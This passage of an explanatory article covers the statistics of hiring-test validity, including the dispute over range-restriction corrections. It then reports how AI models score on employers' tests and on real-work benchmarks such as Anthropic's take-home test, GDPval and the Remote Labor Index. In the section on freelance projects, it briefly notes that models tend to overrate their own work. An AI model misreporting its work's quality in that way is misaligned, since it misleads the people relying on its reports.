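The 54 studies left after these exclusions had an average observed correlation of .26, or .33 after correction for error in the performance measures. The correlation differed little between supervisors' ratings and objective measures of performance, or between soldiers and civilians. It also showed no clear trend with job complexity. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to use work samples across a wide range of occupations. However, only one of the 54 studies tested applicants, and the rest tested people who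 already held the job.

### Correcting for range restriction

The estimate for mental ability fell for a different reason, a dispute more about statistics than data. Suppose a firm gives applicants a bookkeeping test and hires only those who score above 70 out of 100. Their scores are all fairly similar, so differences in their work will mostly come from other things, such as how careful they are. The correlation between score and performance will therefore be weaker among them than among all the applicants. This weakening is called *range restriction*. An employer choosing between applicants needs to know the correlation among all of them, but researchers can observe it only among those who were hired.

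If the firm selected people on the test itself, there is a standard formula for recovering the stronger correlation:

R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation among the workers and R is the estimated correlation among all applicants. U is the standard deviation of the test scores among applicants divided by their standard deviation among workers. If the workers' scores are as spread out as the applicants', U is 1 and R equals r.

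Researchers normally first correct for error in supervisors' ratings, which also weakens the correlation. They divide the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. An observed correlation of .25 with a reliability of .52 becomes .25 / √.52, or .35. If U is 1.5, the range correction then gives .5200 / 1.0725, or .48, almost double the observed correlation.

The .25 in this example matches the average observed correlation in 515 early studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a US government test that supplied the older estimates for mental ability. The .51 in the 1998 ranking started as an observed .28 for medium-complexity jobs. The correction for rating error raised it to .36, and the correction for range raised it to .51.

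Sackett and colleagues accept the formula but argue that most meta-analyses used values of U that were far too high. Calculating U requires applicants' scores, and a concurrent study has no applicants, so meta-analysts took U from the few predictive studies that reported it and applied it to all the others. In a predictive study, the firm may have hired people by their scores on the test being studied. If it hired the top half, the standard deviation among those hired would be 0.60 times that of all applicants, so U would be 1.67.

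In a concurrent study, the workers usually got their jobs in some other way, for example through an interview. People who do well in interviews have only slightly higher test scores on average, so hiring by interview barely narrows the spread of test scores. Sackett and colleagues could find no two different hiring methods that correlated much above .50. With a correlation of .50, a firm that hires 30 percent of its applicants reduces the standard deviation to 0.90, which makes U about 1.11. That would raise the .35 in the example to only about .38. (Strictly, this indirect kind of selection needs a slightly different formula.)

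John Hunter's original analysis of the government test put the standard deviation among workers at 0.67. Indirect selection could narrow the range that much only if employers selected people on something that correlated 0.80 with the test and hired only one applicant in twenty. It seems very unlikely that hundreds of ordinary employers did this. In 264 later studies of the same test, the standard deviation was 0.94.

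Other meta-analysts had estimated U from the share of applicants a firm hired, as if the firm had considered only the test. Sackett and colleagues use data from 174 colleges on the SAT, an American college admission test, to show how inaccurate this can be. The colleges admitted an average of 62 percent of applicants, which would imply a U of 1.54. The actual value was 1.2, because colleges also consider grades and many other factors.

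They recommend not correcting for range restriction in concurrent studies without credible information about the applicants. This probably makes their estimates slightly too low, which they prefer to making them much too high. As a check, they recalculated the estimates assuming the largest amount of indirect range restriction they considered plausible. The validity estimates rose from .42 to .45 for structured interviews, from .33 to .36 for work samples and from .31 to .34 for mental ability tests.

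### The dispute over the revision

The paper appeared online in 2021 and in print in 2022. Paul Sackett has called it the most important of his career and a "course correction" for the field, according to *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, from SIOP, the main American society for psychologists who study work. Some researchers objected strongly. *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation* (Oh, Le and Roth, 2023) disputed the paper's advice against correcting concurrent studies. Sackett and his coauthors restated their case in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), and several more replies followed.

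Kulikowski (2023) argues in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that employers select for mental ability even when they do not test it, because they consider education and interviews, which are both related to ability. This is true, but the revised calculations already allow for much of it. If an employer used an interview that correlates .40 with an ability test to pick 30 percent of applicants, the standard deviation of the test scores would fall only to 0.94 of its value among all applicants. Kulikowski's argument is stronger if employers use several filters, since education, interviews and previous jobs together may be much more closely related to ability than any one of them.

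He also points out that people tend to end up in jobs that suit their ability. But much of that sorting happens before anyone applies, which makes the applicants for a given job more alike. The correction adjusts only for how much more alike the workers are than the applicants.

Kulikowski makes a better argument when he says that .51 and .31 are not comparable, because .51 is for medium-complexity jobs and .31 is for all jobs. For all jobs together, Hunter's analysis of the 515 early studies gave .45, and Sackett and colleagues get .32 from the same studies. The range correction therefore lowers the estimate by about .13, which is still a large drop. The rest of the gap comes from the choice of jobs and the addition of newer studies.

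Other critics object to applying one rule to every kind of test. Earlier research estimated that the standard deviation of workers' scores was about 0.70 times that of applicants' scores for ability tests, but about 0.90 times for personality tests. If 0.70 is right, the formula would raise the new estimate for mental ability from .31 to about .42. The critics also cite older reviews in which predictive and concurrent studies produced similar correlations, and infer that both have about the same amount of range restriction. That may be so, but the similarity is equally consistent with little restriction in either.

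Until better data on applicants are available, the validity of mental ability tests plausibly lies anywhere from about .30 to the low .40s. Structured interviews may therefore not clearly rank first. The estimate of their validity comes from 105 studies of 7,864 people, compared with 884 studies of 88,894 people for mental ability tests, and their validity varies more from one setting to another. Sackett and colleagues estimate that it is below .18 in about one setting in ten. The corresponding value for work samples is .21, although their average validity is lower.

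The dispute matters less for work samples. The estimates in the table fall from .54 to .33, but none of them includes a range correction, so removing one can't explain the fall. If the critics are right, the true figure is somewhat above .33.

### What a validity of .33 means

If scores and performance both follow a normal distribution, an applicant who scores in the top half on a work sample with a validity of .33 has about a 61 percent chance (½ + arcsin(.33)/π) of also being in the top half on the job, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With the old validity estimate of .54, the chance would have been 68 percent.

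The 61 percent figure is slightly high because it relies on the .33 correlation, which assumes a perfect measure of performance. Employers have only supervisors' imperfect ratings, and the observed correlation with those is .26. At that correlation, the chance of being in the top half of the actual ratings is about 58 percent.

Even at these odds, a test can be worth a lot to an employer who hires many people. According to Schmidt and Hunter, the standard deviation of output in skilled jobs is about 32 percent of the average worker's output. If a firm hires the best-scoring 30 percent of applicants, their scores will average 1.17 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying these two figures by the test's correlation with job performance (.33 × 1.17 × 32) gives an expected gain in output of about 12 percent over hiring at random.

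The gain is an average over many hires, so it is much less useful for judging whether one particular candidate can do the job. About four in ten people who score in the top half on the test will perform in the bottom half at work. Someone testing a single candidate, human or machine, cannot rely on these errors averaging out.

A correlation measures how closely applicants' order on the test matches their order on the job, not whether any of them is good enough. The validity could be the same if all the applicants were excellent or all were hopeless. To use a hiring test as a threshold, a tester would also have to find out which score corresponds to acceptable work.

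One remedy is to combine several tests. In the 1998 figures, a work sample and a mental ability test together had a validity of .63. With the revised estimates of .33 and .31, and the same correlation of .38 between the two tests, the same calculation gives only about .39. The second test adds little because it partly measures the same thing as the first. Adding a test can even make predictions worse. Hunter and Hunter calculated that giving an interview the same weight as an ability test would reduce the validity from .53 to .47 at most, because the interview should have counted for much less.

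### Whether predictions weaken with time

A test could predict someone's performance well in the first few months but badly in the third year. Hunter and Hunter describe a study by Richard Klimoski and William Strickland that followed 140 managers for three years. The managers' performance ratings at the start correlated .38 with their ratings at the end. Two supervisors' ratings of the same worker at the same time correlate only .52 to .60, so disagreement between raters probably explains much of the gap between .38 and 1. The rest suggests that the managers, or the demands of their jobs, had changed.

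The managers in the same study also had scores from an assessment centre, where they did exercises simulating a manager's work in front of a panel. These scores correlated .37 with later ratings of their potential for promotion but −.02 with later ratings of their performance. Hunter and Hunter suggest that the panel and the managers' superiors may have shared the same stereotype of a good manager. The study had only 140 people, so the exact numbers are unreliable. Still, a good score on simulated work, or even a good rating in the real job, may not predict performance years later.

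A test can also become outdated and work less well on each new group of applicants. The clearest examples are scored questionnaires about people's backgrounds, known as biodata. In one review, their average validity fell from an initial .66 to .52, .36 and finally .07 in successive follow-up studies. The first figure was probably inflated, because developers choose the questions that happen to work best in their original sample. A questionnaire that an insurance company developed for its sales staff in 1933 had a validity of .22 in 1939 and .08 in 1970.

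Hunter and Hunter reported that how well ability tests predict performance in a given job had essentially not changed over time. Later evidence makes that less certain. In the government's test programme, the average observed correlation was .25 in the earlier studies and .21 in the later ones. A National Academy of Sciences committee found no other notable difference between the two sets, except that the later studies were about twice as large. Roth and colleagues found a similar drop for work samples, from a corrected correlation of .40 in studies published up to 1982 to .31 in later ones. The tests may have become worse at predicting performance, or the older studies may have been less careful.

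At least one biodata questionnaire, the Supervisory Profile Record, kept a validity of .40 over time. Its developers built it with data from 39 organisations, and Hunter and Hunter suggest that pooling so many employers removed the accidental patterns a questionnaire picks up from a single firm. For other biodata questionnaires, they recommend a new check about every three years, with at least 400 workers each time.

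## What happens when an AI takes a hiring test

AI companies and researchers have given language models many of the tests that employers give job applicants. Scores have risen quickly, and on some tests the best models now beat nearly everyone. High scores do not show that a model could do the job. Anthropic, for example, kept recruiting engineers after its own model matched the best applicant on its hiring test for them.

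### Anthropic's take-home test

In November 2023, Anthropic was about to use far more AI chips and had too few performance engineers, who make programs run faster on such chips. Tristan Hume, a lead on their team, advertised on Twitter and got more promising replies than the company could interview. He spent two weeks designing a take-home test and later described its history in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026).

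The test is a work sample. Hume wrote a simulator of an imaginary chip that resembles Google's AI chips. Candidates received a working but slow program for this chip and had four hours to speed it up. The simulator counts the clock cycles the program takes, so nobody has to judge the result. The program searches through branching data, a task Hume chose so that candidates wouldn't need experience with AI.

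The slow program does one thing at a time, but the chip can run several instructions per cycle and apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers. Candidates had to reorganise the program to use these features, and the first version also contained a bug for them to find. Hume wanted the score to depend on many separate improvements instead of a single insight, and included more possible improvements than even strong candidates could finish. He let candidates use AI tools, as they would at work.

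More than 1,000 people have taken the test, and it helped Anthropic hire most of its current performance engineers. Hume's evidence that it predicts good hires is encouraging but informal. One early candidate scored far above everyone else and, soon after starting, found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Anthropic also hired several of the team's best engineers straight from undergraduate degrees because of how they did on the test. But Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance, and Anthropic could observe job performance only among the people it hired. Colleagues may also have known the scores, and in the older work-sample studies, correlations were much higher when the scores were known.

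### How Claude overtook the applicants

Anthropic also gave the test to its own models. By May 2025, more than half the candidates would have done better by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost every candidate's four-hour result.

Hume used Opus 4 to find the point where the problem became hard for the model, and started a second version of the test from there. He also cut the time limit from four hours to two, because finding four free hours had delayed hiring by weeks. The shorter limit probably favoured the models, since people typically spent half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. If they had needed an hour for this in the first version too, the change cut their remaining time from three hours to one.

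The second version of the test lasted several months. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it wrongly concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory prevented further progress. After Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way past the apparent limit. Within two hours it had matched the best human score, set by someone who had used Claude 4 heavily.

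Hume's hint was a small but valuable piece of human help. Anthropic then repeated the test in a more rigorous setup that gives the model extra computation, and the model beat every human two-hour score. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* announced this result in November 2025 and explained in a footnote that the system had made several attempts and selected among them. One candidate can't work on several solutions at once, though an employer who pays for results might not care.

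Hume publicly released the test and the scores below in January 2026. The starting figure comes from the test's documentation, Mintlify's *Welcome to the Performance Challenge*.

| Program | Clock cycles | Speed relative to the starting program |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 147,734 | 1× |
| Opus 4, many hours with extra computation | 2,164 | 68× |
| Opus 4.5, ordinary session (about equal to the best human in two hours) | 1,790 | 83× |
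| Opus 4.5, two hours with extra computation | 1,579 | 94× |
| Sonnet 4.5, many more than two hours with extra computation | 1,548 | 95× |
| Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computation | 1,487 | 99× |
| Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved setup | 1,363 | 108× |

The fastest human solution written without a time limit was still substantially better than any of these, though Hume doesn't give its cycle count. Whether Claude outperformed the best engineers therefore depended on the time limit.

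### The work that the test missed

By then the job had changed too. According to Hume, Anthropic's performance engineers still had plenty to do, but more of it was difficult debugging, designing systems, checking that systems work correctly and simplifying code that Claude had written. He finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared background. The test had sampled the job well in early 2024, but it became less representative, partly because the models took over the work it sampled. This could happen to any work-sample test. Anthropic also acknowledged that the test leaves out collaboration, communication and instincts people develop over years.

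Hume still needed a way to compare human candidates. He did not want to ban AI tools, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce. He considered requiring candidates to do much better than Claude working alone. But Claude works so fast that candidates would constantly be trying to catch up, and they might do best by letting it work without intervening.

Hume first tried a harder problem from his own work, rearranging data efficiently in a chip's memory. Opus 4.5 found a solution he had not thought of. He changed the problem to rule out that solution, but the model still solved it when he gave it longer to think. Hume attributes this to Claude's training data, which contains a lot about the problem because engineers on many kinds of chip have struggled with it.

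For the next version, Hume stopped trying to make the test resemble the job. He regretted the change, but wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". The new test consists of puzzles, inspired by a series of programming games, in which candidates write the shortest program they can with a tiny, very restrictive set of instructions. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume gave it, and colleagues who knew the puzzles less well than he did could still beat the model. Early scores correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work.

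### Newer results on the same kind of work

Scores on the original test have been harder to interpret since its release, because solutions can spread online and enter the training data of later models. *CORAL* (2026), an April study of AI agents working in teams, used the test as one of its tasks and still gave about 1,363 cycles as the best known result. Its scale is linear, from 0 for the starting program to 1 for that result. On this scale, Opus 4's 2,164 cycles would score 0.995 and the best human two-hour result about 0.997, so the differences that mattered to Hume almost disappear.

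*KernelShift* (November 2026), a more recent study of similar work, compared AI agents' code with code that experts had written for real processors. The outcome depended heavily on how good the expert code was. For one routine, the experts' version was only 1.3 times as fast as plain code, and the agents' versions were typically six times as fast as the experts'. For some heavily optimised routines, where the experts had achieved a 25- to 29-fold speed-up, the agents' versions reached only 57 to 69 percent of the experts' speed. A claim that AI beats human engineers at this work means little unless readers know how much effort the engineers had made.

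### OpenAI's interview questions

OpenAI has tested models on questions from its own interviews for research engineers, to help judge whether the models could speed up AI research. The set has 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 short coding problems. It leaves out the conversation with an interviewer, so it is closer to a written test than to the structured interviews that predict people's performance well.

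In January 2025, OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* reported that this small model solved 92 percent of the coding interview problems. OpenAI also asked it to reproduce real changes that employees had made to the company's code, and it succeeded at none. OpenAI suspected that the model had misunderstood the format for using its tools, since it kept trying to use one that didn't exist, even after the testers corrected it. An employer would expect anyone with that interview score to learn which tools the company uses.

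A month later, OpenAI's *deep research system card* reported that a model designed for long research tasks solved 79 percent of the interview coding problems, fewer than o3-mini. But it did better on the real code changes than any earlier model, beating the older o1 by 30 percentage points. In April, OpenAI's *o3 and o4 mini system card* reported near-perfect interview coding scores for both new models and concluded that the test was saturated, meaning too easy to separate good models. The same models reproduced 44 and 39 percent of the real changes.

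Each time, OpenAI warned that a model that does well on its interview questions may not do well on longer work, because the questions take about an hour and real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. In December 2025, OpenAI tested whether its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex could improve AI, using the real code changes and three other tests but no interview questions.

### Tests of ability and judgement

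Most employers use more general tests than these. In 2024, Hickman, Dunlop and Wolf gave GPT-4 two commercial tests that employers use to screen graduates (*The performance of large language models on quantitative and verbal ability tests*). It scored above the 90th percentile on verbal ability but did extremely badly at completing number series. People who excel at one are usually at least passable at the other.

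That weakness did not last long. In Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), Hickman reports that OpenAI's o1 did well on commercial tests for entry-level professional jobs, including the quantitative ones. He was mainly worried about cheating. A recent industry survey had suggested that nearly a third of applicants were using language models on unsupervised tests.

A single high score can also hide inconsistent answers. Klein and Kovacs (2024) found in *The performance of ChatGPT and Bing on a computerized adaptive test* that two early chatbots beat about 95 percent of people on vocabulary. But when a question came up more than once, the chatbots gave different answers 42 percent of the time. Testers can measure this inconsistency by repeating the test, as in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, where each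 of six models took five tests ten times each.

In a situational judgement test, applicants read about a problem at work and choose or rank possible responses. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) found that some models did better than people on such a test. Results were less impressive in the more recent *Artificial Professionalism* (Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave six free chatbots the official practice paper for a test that helps decide which British doctors get specialist training posts. The chatbots averaged 66 percent, with 80 percent on questions that asked for the three best actions and 57 percent on those that asked for a full ranking. The marking was harsher than in the real exam, which gives partial credit for near misses in the rankings. The study also had no comparison group of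 doctors, so it's unclear whether any of the chatbots would have won a post.

Fu and Shi (2025), in *You Are Rejected!*, gave 12 models a personality questionnaire for software engineers. Respondents rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 9. The reference answers are 9 for punctuality but only 3 for longing for success and 4 for curiosity. Most of the models agreed with nearly everything that sounded admirable, so their answers differed considerably from the reference answers, and Fu and Shi concluded that all 12 had failed. That conclusion rests on one questionnaire, which each model took once, and it is weak evidence about the models' engineering ability. A person's claim to finish work before deadlines is at least about past behaviour, but a model has no work history to describe.

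### Why the same score can mean different things

An employer can assume that a person who passes a hiring test also has many ordinary abilities the test doesn't measure, but can't assume this of an AI system. One such ability is recognising the limits of one's knowledge. It often matters at work, yet no ordinary test rewards an answer of "I don't know", as Davis points out in *Using human skills taxonomies and tests as measures of artificial intelligence*.

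Researchers have measured the link between tested and untested skills only among people, so the validity of .33 for work samples describes human workers. For AI systems, the correlation could be higher, lower or zero.

To compare AI systems with people on the same test, a tester would need *measurement invariance*, which means that the same score means the same thing in both groups. Formally, if two test takers have the same ability, their chances of getting any particular score must not depend on which group they belong to:

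P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A wordy arithmetic test lacks this property if one group is reading in a second language, because people who are equally good at arithmetic will get different scores.

A tester can look for such problems question by question. The usual method is to match members of the two groups by total score and compare how often they answer each question correctly. If 60 percent of people with a total of about 70 get a question right, but 95 percent of AI systems with the same total do, the question shows what psychologists call *differential item functioning*. The tester can drop a few such questions, but if there are many, the totals probably reflect different mixtures of abilities for people and AI systems.

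Spain uses exams to help decide who gets specialist training posts in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. In *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions*, García-Hidalgo, Carpio-Salmerón and colleagues (2026) gave the January 2026 exams to 12 configurations of models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best configuration got 94.8 percent of 839 questions right. Average candidates got between 56 and 65 percent in the three professions with published figures.

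The models and people differed in which questions they found hard. The correlation between a question's difficulty for people and for models was only 0.40, partly because all 12 configurations correctly answered the same questions, about 81 percent of the total, so those questions did not differ in difficulty for the models. To account for this, García-Hidalgo and colleagues simulated models that were uniformly better than people but found the same questions hard, and the correlation rose to 0.63. The real models also all correctly answered 147 questions that most candidates got wrong, compared with about 51 in the simulation.

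The researchers point out that this was not a formal test of measurement invariance. Such a test normally needs hundreds of test takers in each group, and it is hard to find hundreds of AI systems that differ enough to count separately. The 12 configurations used only four underlying models. Running one model a thousand times provides a lot of information about that model but very little about AI systems in general. Even models from different developers can be very similar. In Fu and Shi's study, the answers from most pairs of models correlated above 0.7.

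A test could also have measurement invariance and still be misleading about jobs, because the two groups could differ in abilities that it doesn't cover. To check for this, a tester would compare scores with performance ratings from the job:

rating = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

Here group is 0 for people and 1 for AI systems. If c and d are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance in both groups. Suppose that a is 1, b is 0.04, c is −1 and d is 0, with ratings out of 5 and scores out of 100. A person who scores 80 has a predicted rating of 4.2, but an AI system with the same score has a predicted rating of 3.2. The test would still rank AI systems correctly, but an AI system would need an impossible score of 105 to match that person. If d were −0.04, AI systems' scores would not predict their performance.

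Estimating c and d takes job trials with many AI systems, which the test was meant to avoid. A compromise would be to run trials in a sample of jobs and use the results to interpret test scores for similar jobs. Nobody seems to have published such data yet. The closest evidence is probably that Opus 4.5 matched Anthropic's best performance-engineering candidate on the hiring test, while none of the 18 staff the company surveyed thought it could fully do a junior researcher's job. Those are different jobs, and the staff gave opinions rather than rating a trial.

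### Coaching, leaks and training data

People's scores can also be misleading if they have practised for the test or seen the questions. Coaching that teaches the skill itself doesn't make the score misleading, because the applicant becomes better at the job. But coaching in how to spot likely answers raises only the score, and a leaked answer helps with just one question.

*Effects of Proctoring on Online Intelligence Measurement*, a 2025 review, lists studies that compared supervised and unsupervised tests. One randomly assigned 295 Americans to take a test with or without video supervision. The unsupervised group did better only on questions whose answers people could look up. Another found no average difference among about 3,500 British job applicants, and at most 2.2 percent had suspicious scores. Hickman and colleagues point out that before language models, cheating on an ability test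 usually meant finding a clever friend willing to help.

A language model's training data may include textbooks on the subject, thousands of similar questions and the exact test with its answers, so training can amount to both coaching and a leak. Hickman and colleagues note that many of the exam scores OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023 came from practice papers or old versions of exams. OpenAI does not fully disclose its training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had seen the questions. García-Hidalgo and colleagues cite studies in which up to 92 percent of the test material had leaked, and in which models scored lower after researchers reworded the questions.

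Rewording the questions is a better check for memorised answers than the one OpenAI used on its interview questions, some of which it thought might have leaked. OpenAI compared the deep research model's scores with and without web access. Access added only two points on the multiple-choice questions and lowered the coding score, which suggests that the model could not easily find the answers online during the test. But the comparison does not show whether the model had already memorised them.

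Seeing a test beforehand also does not guarantee a high score. The British doctors' practice paper and its answers have been online since 2023, but the six chatbots still lost a third of the marks.

### Testing with unfamiliar tasks

One remedy, proposed by Ng, is to use tasks that the system has never seen. These could be new questions of a familiar kind or a new kind of task. The Spanish exams probably contained new questions of a familiar kind for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out two months before candidates sat them. García-Hidalgo and colleagues caution, however, that the dates don't rule out earlier exposure. The model still answered about 94 percent correctly. New questions reduce the risk of leaked answers, but a model can still benefit from training on many years of similar exams.

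A new kind of task is much harder to prepare for. The ARC-AGI tests use puzzles that require little background knowledge. The first two versions use coloured grids, and the third uses small games without instructions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 97.5 percent on the first version, 88.3 percent on the second and 30.2 percent on the third, all at the same reasoning setting. The last figure was the highest any model had achieved by late July. The designers intended each version to be harder than the last, so unfamiliarity does not explain all of the drop. Developers can prepare for a new format once it is public, and Hume expected his own new test to last only a while.

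Unfamiliar tasks are also a poor substitute for the job. Hume needed puzzles that Claude does badly on, so that human candidates could stand out. Most paid work is much more familiar, so a system could fail every one of those puzzles and still do bookkeeping very well.

Companies can find tasks that are both new and realistic in their own unpublished work. One example is OpenAI's real code changes, which the company considers free of leaks because its code is not accessible from the internet. But outsiders can't inspect those tasks, so they have to trust the company's account of how difficult the tasks are and how fairly it graded the results.

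## Testing AI on samples of real work

A work sample resembles the job more closely than an interview question or a puzzle does. To test AI this way, researchers collect work from people who do the job, give an AI system the same instructions and files, and judge what it produces. Several groups had done this on a large scale by early 2026. Leading models matched or beat professionals on most tasks in one collection but failed nearly all the tasks in another.

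### Building a work sample for AI

The designer of a benchmark based on real work has to decide where the tasks come from, which files the system gets, what human work to compare its output with, who grades that output and what counts as acceptable. Three large benchmarks differ on these choices. OpenAI built GDPval. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index. Mercor, which recruits experts to work for AI developers, built APEX-Agents. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, compares the three and is the source for most of this table.

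| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts devised them, in 44 occupations | Freelancers had done them for paying clients | Experts devised them, in banking, consulting and law |
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 240 | 480 |
| Files supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Many irrelevant files as well |
| Human reference | An expert's version | The work the freelancer delivered | None, only a list of required facts |
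| Grader | Human experts | Human evaluators | An AI model |
| Standard | At least as good as the expert's version | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | Matches the list of facts |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The Remote Labor Index takes its tasks from the most realistic source, past freelance projects. According to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork supplied 550 projects, and the designers kept the 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. By contrast, an expert who invents a task may leave out awkward details that a real client would have included. For APEX-Agents, the designers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham could not tell how far this had moved the tasks away from ordinary work.

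Even real projects lose some detail when they become benchmark tasks. The freelancers received an average of $41 for an old project that had earned them about $600, so they had little reason to reconstruct every circumstance of the job. The benchmark's designers also removed or replaced personal details.

The files supplied with a task affect how much of the job the system has to do. In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must send a client a quote. The system gets the client's request and a price spreadsheet, and is expected to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online. In one APEX-Agents task, a lawyer must decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law. The folder contains the facts of the breach, along with files about an unrelated client and privacy laws from outside the European Union. Office workers also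 have to pick the right document out of many, but an artificially cluttered folder may not be much like a real one.

APEX-Agents is the easiest of the three to grade. About 90 percent of its tasks require a text answer, which a language model grades against a *rubric*, a list of requirements it checks one by one. In GDPval, at least two experts compare the AI's work with a human expert's and say which they prefer, or call it a tie.

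The Remote Labor Index comes closest to an employer's decision. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and judge whether it satisfies the brief at least as well, "such that it would be accepted by a reasonable client". But the evaluators are trained graders imagining a client, and a real client might be less thorough or might reject competent work as a matter of taste.

Scale AI reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because nearly all the early projects were failures. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5 percent of projects at random would agree about 95 percent of the time (.975² + .025²). To tell whether evaluators can recognise acceptable work, one would need to know how often they agreed on the few projects that at least one of them accepted.

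### Why the scores ranged from 4 to 74 percent

The February scores came from different models, but that explains little of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 71 percent on GDPval at its highest reasoning setting and 2.5 percent on the Remote Labor Index at a medium setting.

Task length doesn't explain the difference in scores either. GDPval's tasks took people more than three times as long as those in APEX-Agents, yet the best GDPval score was more than twice as high. The kind of work seems to matter more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing and end in an ordinary office document, which suits language models. The Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it contains a lot of animation, product design, architecture and music. One project, which took the freelancer 60 hours, required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations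 of their features. Models in early 2026 were much weaker at this sort of work.

The two percentages also mean different things. The 74 percent on GDPval, from GPT-5.2 Pro, is the share of comparisons in which graders liked the model's work at least as much as a human expert's (60 percent wins and 14 percent ties). Two equally good experts who never tied would each score 50 percent. The score doesn't measure how much of the model's work was good enough to use, because an employer might accept both versions of an easy report and neither version of a hard one.

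Hindsight may have helped the models on some GDPval tasks. About 5 percent of the tasks are set at a date that has since passed. One task is to write a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

On the other two benchmarks, the test setup probably held the models back. In the first tests on the Remote Labor Index, models had one hour per project and computers with little of the relevant software installed. Some ran Linux, where Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't work, so models had to use free substitutes. On APEX-Agents, models had to manage 79 special tools, many of which only repackaged ordinary programming tools they could already use. A human designer would also do badly in an hour on an unfamiliar computer, and an employer would learn little from the result.

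### From 2.5 to 15.8 percent on freelance projects

When the Remote Labor Index came out in October 2025, the best system, an agent called Manus, completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. Those projects were mostly cheap, and Scale AI calculated that Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 that clients had paid the freelancers. Weighted by money, as in Mann's basket of jobs, its score was 1.2 percent.

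Nearly 18 percent of the early failed submissions had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 36 percent were incomplete or malformed, such as videos that broke off early. The most common problem, found in 46 percent, was work below a professional standard. One agent was asked to change the cut of the diamond in a client's picture of a ring, but it generated two new rings, which did not match each other, instead of editing the picture. Agents succeeded mostly at sound effects, logos and other images, and short reports, which they could make from scratch.

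By July 2026, the best score had risen to 15.8 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that score for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, and 6.3 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some early news stories gave Fable 5 a score of 16.1 percent. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, explains that American export controls had interrupted the test after 218 of the 240 projects. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its score would have been 14.6 percent. The later score of 15.8 percent matches 38 successes out of 240.

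With only 240 projects, chance can noticeably affect the scores. If the projects are a random sample of similar freelance work, the 95 percent margin of error on Fable 5's score is about 4.6 points either way, so its true success rate could be from about 11 to 20 percent. Fable 5 is clearly better than the systems of 2025, but Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.5 by only five projects, which could easily be luck.

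Part of the rise probably came from better equipment. The newer models could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and with a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent as a critic. Models tend to overrate their own work, so the critic opens the files, compares them with the brief and sends them back until it approves them or the budget runs out. More time and software alone had not been enough earlier, since Opus 4.5 scored only 3.75 percent after an upgrade of that kind. The models and the set-up changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

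The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models. Half the original projects cost the client $200 or less. A system that spent its full limit could therefore cost nearly as much as a freelancer on many projects, and more on the cheapest, while failing five times out of six. An employer who could reliably spot the failures might still find the system worthwhile.

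The Center for AI Safety also looked at whether models fail more often on projects that take people longer. METR and others often summarise a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. This measure works well for software, but on the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human time rose, and may have risen slightly. Models could not transcribe music or try out a fast-moving video game, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

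One explanation is that the kind of work matters so much that it hides any effect of length. For example, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a METR finding that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model operates a computer by looking at the screen. If the short projects in a sample need a lot of clicking and the long ones need a lot of code, length will not predict failure. A tester therefore can't assume that a system that passes a two-day assignment would pass every two-hour one in the same job.

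The July results do not cover newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Agents did somewhat better that month on another set of real-world tasks, from the University of California, Berkeley. They completed only about one in four, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026).

### Automated judges and a faked render

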